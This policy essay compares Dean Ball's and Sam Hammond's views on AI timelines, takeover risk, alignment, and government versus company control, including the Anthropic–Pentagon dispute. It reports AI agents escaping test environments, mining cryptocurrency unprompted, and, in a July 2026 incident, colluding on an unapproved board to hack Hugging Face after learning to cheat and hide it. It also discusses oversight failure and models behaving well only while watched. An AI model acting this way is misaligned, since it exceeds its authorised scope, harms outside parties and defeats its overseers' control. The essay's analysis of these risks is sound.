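Waiting times, backlogs, error rates and the success rate of new claims are better evidence of whether an institution is failing than volume alone. If twice as many people appeal a refused benefit and the same proportion win, AI has probably helped people who used to give up, and the agency's workload was low partly because people it had wrongly refused did not appeal. If the proportion who win falls sharply, most of the new appeals have no merit.

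How an institution responds also matters. A court has adapted if it uses software to sort routine cases and keeps waiting times and errors steady. Only a backlog that keeps growing after serious attempts at reform would show that the old institution can't do the job.

### Observations that would decide it

Some results should arrive soon. OpenAI aims to build an AI system by March 2028 that can do research and advance the field, and METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, though it wasn't confident. In Hammond's timeline, courts are overwhelmed in 2032–2035, so signs of serious strain should be visible by about 2031.

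| What to watch | Would support fast change | Would support the sceptics | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement-heavy tasks | METR's staff adopt evaluations that AI designed | Models still do well mainly where software can check the answer | End of 2027 |
| Real tasks at AI companies | Reliable task lengths catch up with the benchmark trend | The gap keeps growing | End of 2027 |
| Automated research | Research keeps accelerating with few people involved | People's share of the work limits the speed | Mid-2028 |
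| Courts and agencies | Waits grow most where filing is cheap, despite reforms | Filings rise but waits and errors stay about the same | 2031 |
| The wider economy | Output per worker rises sharply in many industries | Use spreads widely but output grows much as before | Early 2030s |

The rows can have different outcomes. Research could accelerate while hospitals and builders change slowly, which would fit Ball's forecast fairly well. Courts could also fail under the volume of chatbot filings even if AI stopped improving now. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast will take longest to confirm because it covers decades, but a sharp rise in output across many industries by the early 2030s would be strong evidence against it.

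## Whether advanced AI would act against people

People who expect equally fast progress in AI can still disagree about whether a very capable system would act against people without being told to. Ball expects machines smarter than people within about a decade, but thinks it highly unlikely that they will take over or wipe people out. He disagrees with safety advocates more on this question than on any other. If he came to share Tegmark's view of the danger, much of his case for waiting to regulate would fail, because a society that has lost control of its machines can't learn from the mistake.

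People in the field call such an estimate their p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent and that Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is at least a thousand times Ball's 0.01 per cent.

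These people are partly answering different questions. Hinton's estimate is for extinction, while Amodei's phrase could include a terrible attack that people planned. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats misuse and loss of control as separate kinds of disaster, though both could happen. Ball's improvised figure covered only a deadly takeover by AI, and his reasons are more useful than the figure.

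### How much intelligence can do

Ball thinks safety advocates argue in a circle. In *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", he complains that they assume a superintelligence could do almost anything and, when asked how, answer that it would be superintelligent. When Congressman Don Beyer asked why he was sceptical of existential risk, Ball made the argument more briefly on Hyperdimensional, saying he thinks the returns to intelligence are "VERY high, but not infinitely high".

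The blogger alont, in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, answers two arguments from Ball's *2023*. The first uses the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that some systems are so complex that the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. A machine trying to bring down an economy might therefore have to try something and watch what happened, as a person would. The second is a thought experiment about a baby who is certain to grow up with an enormous IQ but whose teacher is Aristotle. Ball doubts that this child would reinvent modern science, because nobody in ancient Greece had the accumulated knowledge to start from.

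alont accepts both points and denies that they settle much. People can't predict complex systems perfectly either, and they have still reshaped the planet. Nor would an AI start where Aristotle's pupil did, since it would have most of what humanity has published. alont asks readers to imagine an alien mind in a data centre that makes 10,000 copies of itself, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, while the rest of the world stands still. In one day the copies would do about 274 years of work.

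That figure adds up work that the copies do in parallel. Each copy gets only ten days of thinking per day, so a task in which every step depends on the last would go at most ten times faster. If the outside world is frozen, the copies also can't run experiments in it, which is the kind of limit Ball has in mind. But some work is easy to divide. Ten thousand copies can each check a different program for flaws, and Mythos has already shown that AI is good at finding them.

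*what if superintelligence is just weak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the objection more bluntly, arguing that an AI doesn't have to be all-powerful, only better than people. It says Ball spends too long on extravagant claims, such as Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a few frames of a falling apple. Ball may well be right about that claim, but building a weapon doesn't require such an ability.

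A commenter adds that Ball's reasoning would equally show that humans could never cause human extinction. That conclusion is less absurd than the commenter thinks, because extinction is very hard to bring about. Breakthrough Journal, a magazine sceptical of technological doom, describes a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. But a nuclear war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more, and an AI could take control without killing everyone. So Ball's argument about the limits of intelligence is stronger as a case against AI causing extinction than as a case against an AI takeover.

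### Four obstacles

The central passage of *2023*, which alont quotes, lists what would stop a hostile superintelligence even if it had no safeguards. It would need capital, as well as knowledge that people deliberately hide and that nobody can deduce from first principles. It would also have to deal with complex, hard-to-predict systems, and it would keep running into procedures with built-in human supervision. Ball's confidence comes from "the combination of them", and he doesn't claim that any one would be enough.

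The four obstacles together protect people only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI has a one in five chance of getting past each. If the chances are independent, it gets past all four 0.16 per cent of the time. But an AI that is good at raising money is probably also good at deceiving its supervisors. Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI is capable enough to pass each obstacle 90 per cent of the time, and an 80 per cent chance that it is weaker and passes each only 2.5 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing any single obstacle is still one in five, but its chance of passing all four is now about 13 per cent.

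Ball could answer that the obstacles are different in kind, because building a factory takes months however clever the builder is. That seems right for physical capital, but money is easier to acquire. alont cites ROME, an agent from researchers affiliated with Alibaba, which got out of its test environment during training and started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. This shows that an agent can start acquiring resources on its own, but not that it could keep them, since people noticed.

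Ball's example of hidden knowledge is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, where much of what the staff know has never been written down. alont replies that people steal secrets all the time. At least eight Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and in 2025 nine TSMC engineers took more than 1,000 photographs of confidential process diagrams. But diagrams contain only the knowledge that someone has written down. Even with its spies' help, the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until 1949, which suggests that stolen knowledge saves time but doesn't remove the need for factories and skilled people.

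Ball told Beyer that companies will also guard their data. Anyone who runs a chip factory with AI agents, he said, will demand firm guarantees that the developer won't share what the agents learn with a competing factory. Developers and customers will therefore both control what each agent sees, and people can deliberately limit what it knows. Ball says agents' lack of access to data is already the main thing that stops him from using them for more of his own work, and he expects much of the world to remain "illegible" to AI in this way.

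The market pressure he describes does act on companies, but their employees are often careless. alont cites a 2026 survey in which 48 per cent of employees admitted to uploading sensitive company or customer information to chatbots. A contract with the developer doesn't prevent such uploads or limit what an agent could learn by breaking into a rival's computers.

alont argues that human supervision works only if the supervisors know what they are dealing with and the AI can't fool them. Ball doesn't seem to have answered this directly. A more awkward problem for him is that all four obstacles are obstacles to an AI working from outside. The LessWrong post quotes his own prediction that Claude, Anthropic's AI, may become so embedded in infrastructure and large organisations that people will struggle to imagine life if it "turned off". By then, companies would have given AI systems budgets,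 data and much of the supervisory work. Ball wants AI to spread quickly, but its spread would weaken the obstacles he relies on.

He can reply that people will learn a lot along the way. The LessWrong post compares his argument to the economist Robin Hanson's 2008 argument to Yudkowsky that innovation happens in too many places for a single AI to race ahead of everyone else. The post's author objects that this argument is about how quickly and widely AI power will spread, not whether it is safe in the end. A commenter there argues, more fairly, that if AI improves gradually, people have time to prepare, and what happens 20 years after the first dangerous system depends on what they did in those 20 years. People who accept this view tend to worry less about a sudden revolt and more about the slow loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

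### The exception for biology

Ball makes one exception, for biological weapons. He told Beyer that an AI might plausibly design one that could wipe out humanity, and that people are vulnerable to such an attack. The obstacles are lower because a disease spreads without further capital or planning. He is reassured that the remedy is the biosecurity he already supports against human misuse. DNA screening, for example, works the same way whether a terrorist or an AI placed the order.

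This is a sensible reason to favour screening, but if AI-designed pathogens are a plausible route to extinction, his estimate of "highly unlikely" depends partly on governments and companies adopting good defences and maintaining them as AI improves. Another commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that even a very bad engineered pathogen would kill most people, let alone everyone. That may be true, but Ball doesn't make this argument, and his exception is hard to reconcile with a figure like 0.01 per cent unless he counts a pandemic separately from a takeover.

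### Conquest or commerce

Even if an AI did want power, Ball would expect it to pursue resources and its own survival by creating enormous economic value. He told 80,000 Hours that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses. He argues that wars are expensive and destroy more than they gain, and that in his experience more intelligent people look for deals that leave everyone better off.

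Companies trade partly because the law punishes theft and they need customers, workers and suppliers. An AI that needed people less would have less reason to bargain with them. War is also a burden mainly for whoever has to raise the army. Rob Wiblin raised this point with Ball, describing a country that hands most of its military decisions to AI because human commanders are too slow to keep up with rivals. Such an AI would already control most of the weapons, so it wouldn't have to start an uprising.

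Ball replied that when he was in government, officials had the opposite problem and could hardly get AI into military operations. Different companies make the equipment, and much of it can't exchange data. He thought connecting everything would take 15 to 20 years or more, and pointed out that some nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s. Wiblin said that a government could hand decisions to AI without replacing the submarines. Ball agreed, but thought it would be unwise to do this without proper oversight and doubted that it would happen. He said that no leader in a democracy would have a reason to give AI control of the government, though an autocracy was harder to predict. Wiblin replied that a leader who wanted to seize power and keep it might find an obedient AI army very attractive.

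Slow procurement does allow more time. The rest of Ball's answer relies on officials having the good sense to stop, though he usually trusts them less than that. He also said that people would want to keep "at least the illusion" of human control over organisations, but an illusion of control would not prevent a coup.

Ball does expect people to lose control in a looser sense. He thinks AI may become a character in world history, much as "the market" is now, with incentives that people can study but only partly determine. In the strongest version of his claim, humanity lost control of technology 50,000 years ago. He and Wiblin therefore disagree about the narrower possibility that AI systems will pursue their own aims against human resistance.

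### Whether alignment is going well

Ball also told Beyer that researchers have made more progress on alignment than many of them would have expected ten years ago. He doubts that anyone will ever "solve" it and expects people to muddle through. By alont's account, he compares alignment to a car's powertrain rather than its airbags, because it is part of what makes the product work. A model that does what its user wants is a better product, so companies have good reason to keep improving alignment.

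alont thinks this confuses alignment with control. A company can show a customer that its model refuses to help with a biological weapon, and the customer will pay for that. Nobody can yet show that a model has good aims and isn't just behaving well while people watch. Markets would then reward visible good behaviour, which could hide a problem as easily as fix it.

Ball himself made a very similar point, telling 80,000 Hours that if AI was creating a lot of value, a world in which people had solved alignment would be "very hard to disentangle" from one in which they hadn't. If so, good behaviour so far is weak evidence that alignment is going well. It is still some evidence, because a model that misbehaved constantly would clearly be misaligned, and today's commercial models mostly do what people ask. There are also better tests than watching how a model behaves. In an audit that Dillingham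 and his colleagues cite, auditors found a model's hidden goal by inspecting its weights and training data.

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark described work with three MIT students on recursive scalable oversight, in which people check a fairly weak AI, which checks a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to a superintelligence. He said that control failed 92 per cent of the time in their most optimistic scenario, and he invited anyone with a better method to publish it. The result shows how much progress Ball's "muddling through" would have to make, but it doesn't give the chance of disaster in the real world. It is a calculation about one method applied to a system far smarter than people, and nobody has to build that system before better methods exist.

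Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the first try, and Ball finds this unreasonable. alont defends the claim as being about the point at which an AI system becomes able to stop people from correcting it. Engineers can learn from failures before that point, but a later failure may be permanent, and people may not notice when a new model reaches that point. Engineers will probably see milder versions of a failure first if AI improves in small steps, but they may not if it improves in large jumps.

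Whether advanced AI would act against people depends largely on how AI improves itself. Ball expects AI to automate much of AI research, but he doesn't expect a leap. He pictures progress as many small S-curves, each of which rises steeply and then flattens as researchers use up an idea. Automated research would speed up progress along each curve, but the curve would still flatten. He told Daniel Kokotajlo that Kokotajlo seemed to treat the supply of better algorithms as almost infinite. In late 2025 he thought AI was not close to being able to pursue a big idea through weeks or months of experiments, so people would still have to do that. He was quite unsure what would happen if AI took over this work too.

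Tegmark compares a loop without people in it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which one atom sets off two, then four, then eight. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with both Tegmark's chain reaction and Ball's S-curve, since progress also speeds up on the steep part of an S-curve. Further doublings would support Tegmark's view, while a slowdown would support Ball's.

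### Hammond's different worry

Hammond doesn't share Ball's reasons and doesn't seem to have put a probability on losing control of AI. His plan for a Manhattan Project and his 2024 theses show that he takes the danger seriously, but he expects most of the trouble to come from agents that do roughly what their users ask.

The Center for Humane Technology introduced its interview with him as a search for a path between centralised control and "uncontrollable chaos". In his account, both dangers can come from AI that works properly, such as AI lawyers that overwhelm the courts. He therefore considers the effects on institutions a blind spot of AI safety, because researchers could completely solve alignment and still leave governments unable to function.

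Misalignment still matters, as the ending of Hammond's own story of American decline shows. If weak institutions make a dangerous release more likely, an advocate who fears losing control of AI should want strong ones. Misalignment could also weaken institutions. A few thousand agents that ignored their instructions could overload a court or a bank's fraud department just as obedient ones could, and nobody would know whom to hold responsible.

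In his 2026 definition of Super Intelligence, Hammond also accepts a premise of most arguments about misalignment, that present agents pursue goals over long stretches of work. Safety advocates have argued for this, while many sceptics call AI a tool, like a spreadsheet, and deny that it can have goals at all. Hammond doesn't concede that agents choose their own goals or would resist being switched off. But once someone accepts that agents pursue goals for weeks, it makes little sense to dismiss misalignment as science fiction. The remaining questions are whether the goals are the ones people intended and whether anyone can stop an agent when they aren't.

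### The attack on Hugging Face

Ball set out all these arguments before July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. He had started work at OpenAI less than a week earlier.

The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack an outside company. METR reviewed the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

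Breakthrough Journal attributes this to bad engineering. The training process sometimes rewarded the models for cheating that no one had noticed, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately turned off safeguards that its commercial products use. The article sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It argues that every well-known incident has involved models in tests meant to find their limits, and compares these tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to extremes.

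The article also calls misalignment "incoherent", because people apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a weapon and to one that ignores an instruction not to hack a website. Separating misuse from misalignment removes most of this difficulty. A model that helps a criminal is doing what its user asked, while the agents in July did something that no one, including OpenAI, had asked for.

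Someone who thinks the incident does show misalignment can accept nearly all of the article's explanation. Training rewarded behaviour that its designers didn't intend, and the models carried it into a new setting. Safety researchers have long predicted this kind of misalignment, which doesn't require consciousness or a wish to harm anyone. The two readings differ mainly over what to expect next. Engineers can fix a weak test environment and missing safeguards, if those were the causes. But if the cause was training that can't distinguish success from undetected cheating, stronger containment will hold the next models only until they are capable enough to escape it.

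The comparison with test flights is also less reassuring than the article suggests. Prototype aircraft usually crash over a test range, but these agents left their test environment and damaged a company that had not agreed to take part.

The attack counts most clearly against Ball's claim that developers can limit what agents know. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep these agents apart and failed. A company with paying customers and its safeguards switched on might do better, but it now looks harder to give his chip factory the guarantee it needs. The attack also counts somewhat against his view of incentives. These capable agents had no commercial reason to break into another company, but did so because of what their training had rewarded. An AI's incentives may come from a scoring system that its developer got slightly wrong, regardless of what would be profitable in the wider economy.

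The attack provides much less evidence about a takeover. The agents wanted information about a test, which is very different from wanting power. They didn't need capital or rare industrial knowledge, and people discovered the attack within days. Ball could fairly count it as a limited failure of the kind society learns from.

OpenAI's next decision also gives some support to his suspicion that no leading company would release a model able to overthrow the government. Tegmark had replied that Amodei and Altman both kept going after speaking of a serious chance of catastrophe, so they were evidently comfortable with a risk of 5 per cent or more. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But an unreleased model can still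 do harm, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on general release either. Staying within an authorised scope is also a basic part of alignment, and OpenAI had not achieved it in its newest model.

Neither Ball nor Hammond appears to have published a full response to the attack. Ball's view had already shifted a little. A commenter who defends him on the LessWrong post says that Ball used to rule out extinction altogether and now calls it highly unlikely. The commenter also quotes him as saying that alignment may become "a more central issue for me again", depending on how well it works in widely used smarter-than-human AI. Hammond's November warning about untested agents in government is the closest he has come to a response.

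### What would change their minds

Ball's remark about widely used AI gives a fairly good test of his position. He should become much more worried if released products, with their safeguards on, often went beyond their instructions in ordinary work. He should also become much more worried if agents working for rival companies pooled data that their developers had promised to keep separate, or if an agent acquired money and computing power that people couldn't get back. Failures in a test with the safeguards off should worry him less, though more than they would have before one of those tests harmed an outside company.

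Several quiet years wouldn't reassure most safety advocates in the same way, because an AI that behaved well only until it was strong enough to resist would also produce them. These advocates need evidence about what happens inside the models. For example, researchers could plant hidden goals in many models and ask auditors to find them without telling them what to look for. If the auditors almost always succeeded, and kept succeeding as the models became more capable, the claim that nobody can distinguish real alignment from good behaviour would be much weaker. A published control method should also shift Tegmark's view if its failure rate was closer to his standard for nuclear reactors than to 92 per cent.

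Ball can call a single incident a lesson learned with tolerable harm, and his critics can call the same incident a warning. A trend would be harder for either side to explain away. Developers could report how often each new model's agents exceed their instructions per thousand tasks under the same safeguards. If the rate falls as models improve, alignment is at least keeping up with capability on the failures people can detect. If the rate rises, or if failures become rarer but much more damaging, muddling through is not working.

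Hammond will have been right to put institutions first if most serious incidents over the next few years come from agents that follow a user's instructions. If most come from agents that nobody told to do damage, courts and agencies will still need rebuilding, but misalignment will be one of the main reasons.

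## Whether the state or the AI companies should control frontier AI

Even if advanced AI never acts against anyone, somebody will control it, and Ball fears that it will be the national security agencies. This is his fourth reason for accepting rules on catastrophic risk, and Ball thinks it may be the most important one. The argument has four steps:

1. Once a model could serve as a weapon, the agencies will get involved whether or not a law invites them.
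2. When they understand what frontier AI can do, they will try to keep it for themselves and the people they approve.
3. Denying that the danger exists only delays this.
4. Anyone who distrusts the state should therefore help to define a narrow role for it first, with private bodies between officials and the companies.

He thinks a state monopoly would give the government an unprecedented means of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the knowledge and growth that AI could bring.

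The last step is weak because a law can give officials a narrow role without taking away the other powers they already have. The law might still restrain them, since a judge can enforce it and officials who have some control may not try to get more. Ball quotes Tyler Cowen, who wants governments to have some control, "and the feeling of control, but not too much control". But officials who test models gain staff, contacts and inside knowledge, which would help them expand their role later. Ball claims only that his approach offers "at least some fighting chance". Two confrontations between the government and Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how good that chance is.

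### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The first dispute began with a contract in the summer of 2024, under President Biden, Ball told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Ball explains that Anthropic agreed to let the Defense Department use its Claude model for classified work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or to control weapons that find and kill targets with no human involved. The Trump administration reviewed these terms in July 2025, accepted them and expanded the deal. Ball was working in the White House at the time, though not on this deal. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only language model the military could use on classified systems.

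In September 2025 the department began to insist on "all lawful uses". Anthropic later told the court that it had offered to give up every restriction in its government usage policy except those two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, explains that it kept them because present AI makes too many mistakes to choose targets by itself, and because a promise to obey the law protects people less when AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that the law doesn't yet address. According to Ball, officials said they had no immediate plans for either use but objected to a private company setting any such limit.

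On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also said he would forbid military contractors to have "any commercial relations" with Anthropic. Zvi pointed out in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that the formal notice was much narrower, stopping contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) dates the notice to 4 March and adds that the military was reportedly relying heavily on Claude in its war with Iran at the time.

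The department had sent two notices under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the department had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In her dissent, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen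 LeCraft Henderson argued that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the ban on Claude in defence work remained in force.

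### Whose terms should apply?

Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, made a serious argument for its position on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he says that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and asks, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" These limits are much broader than the two that Anthropic says it insisted on. An arms maker would have little use for a supplier that forbids all weapons development, but could still use one that forbids only fully autonomous weapons for most of its work.

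*Clawed* describes two more specific worries. Anthropic might withdraw Claude during a military operation, or another contractor might supply the department with a product built on Claude, which would then be subject to Anthropic's limits. The second seems harder to deal with, because the department may not know which of its tools depend on Claude until one refuses an order.

Ball partly agrees with the department. A jet maker can say that its plane isn't certified to fly above a certain altitude, but he thinks it probably shouldn't forbid the air force to fly there. Anthropic's terms seem to him more like the second kind of limit, and he thinks the military was probably unwise to accept them. However, defence contracts routinely restrict how the military uses products. Starlink, for example, limits the countries where customers can use its service. No law bans such limits, and two administrations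 had signed contracts with Anthropic's.

Ball therefore thought the department should have cancelled the contract and explained why. He thought it could also have written a procurement rule against such limits in classified work, with a deadline for subcontractors to waive them. Hegseth's announcement went so much further that Ball called it attempted "corporate murder". He compared it to the military asking to buy everyone's Google searches and threatening to label Google a supply chain risk if it refused. He argued that private property means little if an owner can't refuse to sell.

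This comparison fits Hegseth's announcement better than the formal notice. Under the notice, Anthropic lost its defence work but kept its models and its other customers. Ball's procurement rule would also have shut Anthropic out of contractors' classified work if the company had refused to change its terms. But it would have applied to every supplier, with time to comply and no accusation that any of them was a threat. Ball and the department disagree more about what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms than about who should set military policy. Ball has the better argument on what the government may do, especially because the department had not given the same label to DeepSeek, which he describes as linked to the Chinese military.

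He also expected the designation to make investors more cautious about American AI. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. But it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the most any company has ever raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The dispute clearly did not deter investors, though they might have paid even more without it.

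A contract is also a weak way to protect the public from surveillance. Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'* reports that the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI for similar classified work. A buyer with several suppliers can choose whichever one objects least. Ball would prefer a law, though he thinks Congress passes so few that people who want results look for other means. He ends *Clawed* by warning readers not to assume that "democratic" control is the same as government control, which is fair, though Anthropic's terms of service aren't democratic either.

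Neither Hammond nor FAI as an institution appears to have taken a public position on the dispute, though Ball was a senior fellow at FAI when he wrote *Clawed*. Hammond's general views could support either side. They could support the government because a capable state can't let its suppliers decide what its army may do, or the company because a state that remains under the rule of law doesn't punish a company for criticising it.

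The rest of the right is divided too. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* calls it unprecedented to apply the label to an American company in apparent retaliation for a failed negotiation. A Trump-aligned think tank has urged the appeals court not to rehear the case, pointing to Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

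### Review before release

The second confrontation was the export order that made Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The voluntary testing programme that President Trump had ordered ten days earlier wasn't due until July. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball argues that on paper Anthropic had every reason to think it could release Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, without explicit permission. The government had known about Mythos for more than two months, and its public statements all suggested that companies could go ahead.

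The order was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such a letter on AI models unprecedented. The order applied to Anthropic's own staff because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

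Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government was worried about people getting around Fable's safeguards, mostly by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this sound harmless. But according to a Fortune newsletter reprinted as MEXC's *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (2026), many security experts agreed with the company, and over 100 signed a letter saying that the models did more for defenders than for attackers.

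The warning had come from Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the White House himself. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Jeremy Kahn, who wrote the newsletter, found it hard to believe that Amazon was trying to sabotage a company it partly owned, but he thought Amazon owed the public a better explanation.

Kahn quotes Ball as saying that AI "is licensed now", but under requirements that change constantly and that the administration itself doesn't know. Ball also said that by insisting it was not regulating AI, the administration gave itself an excuse to oppose any law that would limit its power. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he writes that secret requirements are a problem even for a cooperative company, because it can't meet a safety standard that nobody has written.

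Late in June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to about 100 American companies, according to the LessWrong post *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*. On 30 June it lifted the controls. In a letter quoted by Mint, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

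The official plan therefore stayed voluntary, but the government obtained a promise about models that Anthropic had not yet built. Neither Congress nor the White House Accord had created a formal process by early December. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting, with the power to keep failed models off the market. That is much more than Ball wants, but the paper also calls the present arrangement "opaque and ad hoc".

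These events show that giving officials a narrow role doesn't confine the government if it keeps its other powers. The power to stop Fable came from export law, not from the new testing programme, so the events don't show that a small official role grows into a large one. If Ball wants a law that effectively limits officials, it would have to bar them from using export or procurement powers to get around the agreed process.

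In the Pentagon case, the procurement law that the appeals court interpreted already entitled a company to notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic says the Secretary skipped both, but the court held that any such failings were harmless because correcting them would not have changed his decision. The court also read the phrase "otherwise manipulate" broadly enough to cover a company that openly restricts its own product, although Anthropic says Congress aimed the law containing that phrase at hostile foreign actors. Judges can interpret a future AI law just as broadly unless Congress defines its terms carefully.

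Another difficulty is that courts are slow. The appeals court ruled on the designation nearly seven months after it was made, while the Fable order lasted less than three weeks. A company facing an order like that will usually negotiate, even if it expects to win in court, because its competitors may have better models by the time it wins. Requiring a judge to review the order within a few days would help more than a statement of principle.

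Ball seems to know this. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the post that launched his new team's blog at OpenAI in August, opens with James Madison's question of whether it was enough to trust "parchment barriers" against "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison thought it wasn't, and wanted institutions strong enough to resist one another. Ball's private overseers are meant to do something similar, but they would operate under a government licence, so a determined president could put pressure on them too.

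### Companies more powerful than governments

Some people fear the opposite, that a few AI companies will become too powerful for any government to control. Ball shares this fear to some extent and worries about a $50 trillion OpenAI. In Hammond's story of American decline, technology companies end up doing most of the government's work.

In 2026 the American government was still the stronger side. Anthropic turned off its two best models within hours of receiving a letter from the government, though it could raise $81 billion in a day. But the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic collapsed, so it evidently found the model hard to replace. If the army, the tax office and the courts all depended on one company's AI, an order to stop using it would hurt the government at least as much as the company.

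Ball's remedies are mostly indirect. With disclosure, the public would learn what the companies have built, which would help voters decide what to do but wouldn't reduce anyone's power. Private overseers could take away a company's protection from lawsuits, but that threat would matter little to a company worth $50 trillion. Open models are probably his strongest answer, because nobody can raise the price of a model that people already have on their own computers, or cut off access to it. But they are hard to reconcile with his exception for catastrophic misuse, since a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous for the same reason that it would weaken a monopoly.

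Hammond relies more on the state. He wants stricter oversight of the AI laboratories and a government with enough technical skill to carry it out. This deals with corporate power more directly, but a government that can control the richest company in the world can also do to it what the Pentagon tried to do to Anthropic. Hammond acknowledges this danger in his picture of a narrow corridor but says little about how to avoid it. Courts help, as Judge Lin's ruling shows, but they are slow.

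The dangers of state control and corporate power could also occur together. Kahn thinks Amazon, Microsoft and Google could end up as the only companies the government trusts to sell frontier AI, because they are best placed to check who their customers are. Officials would then decide who could use the technology, and the three companies would collect the revenue. A smaller developer would have to satisfy both the officials and the three companies. The government and the companies would each have a reason to protect the other's position, which neither Ball's fear of the state nor the usual fear of large companies fully addresses.

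Having several suppliers would ease both problems. A department that can buy from three companies doesn't need to punish one that refuses its terms, and a customer with three choices is harder to exploit. This is a good reason to be wary of rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. But having several suppliers wouldn't be enough by itself, because all three might agree to the same surveillance, and only a law can rule that out.

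### Does the view serve the industry?

Ball's critics have suggested that he is really after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to control. The suspicion is understandable, since he opposes most laws that would cost AI companies money, and his own plan protects companies that join it from many lawsuits. When he published the plan, he was a fellow at Fathom, his partner on private oversight. He now works for OpenAI, where his team reports to the chief strategy officer, according to *Dean Ball*, a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project.

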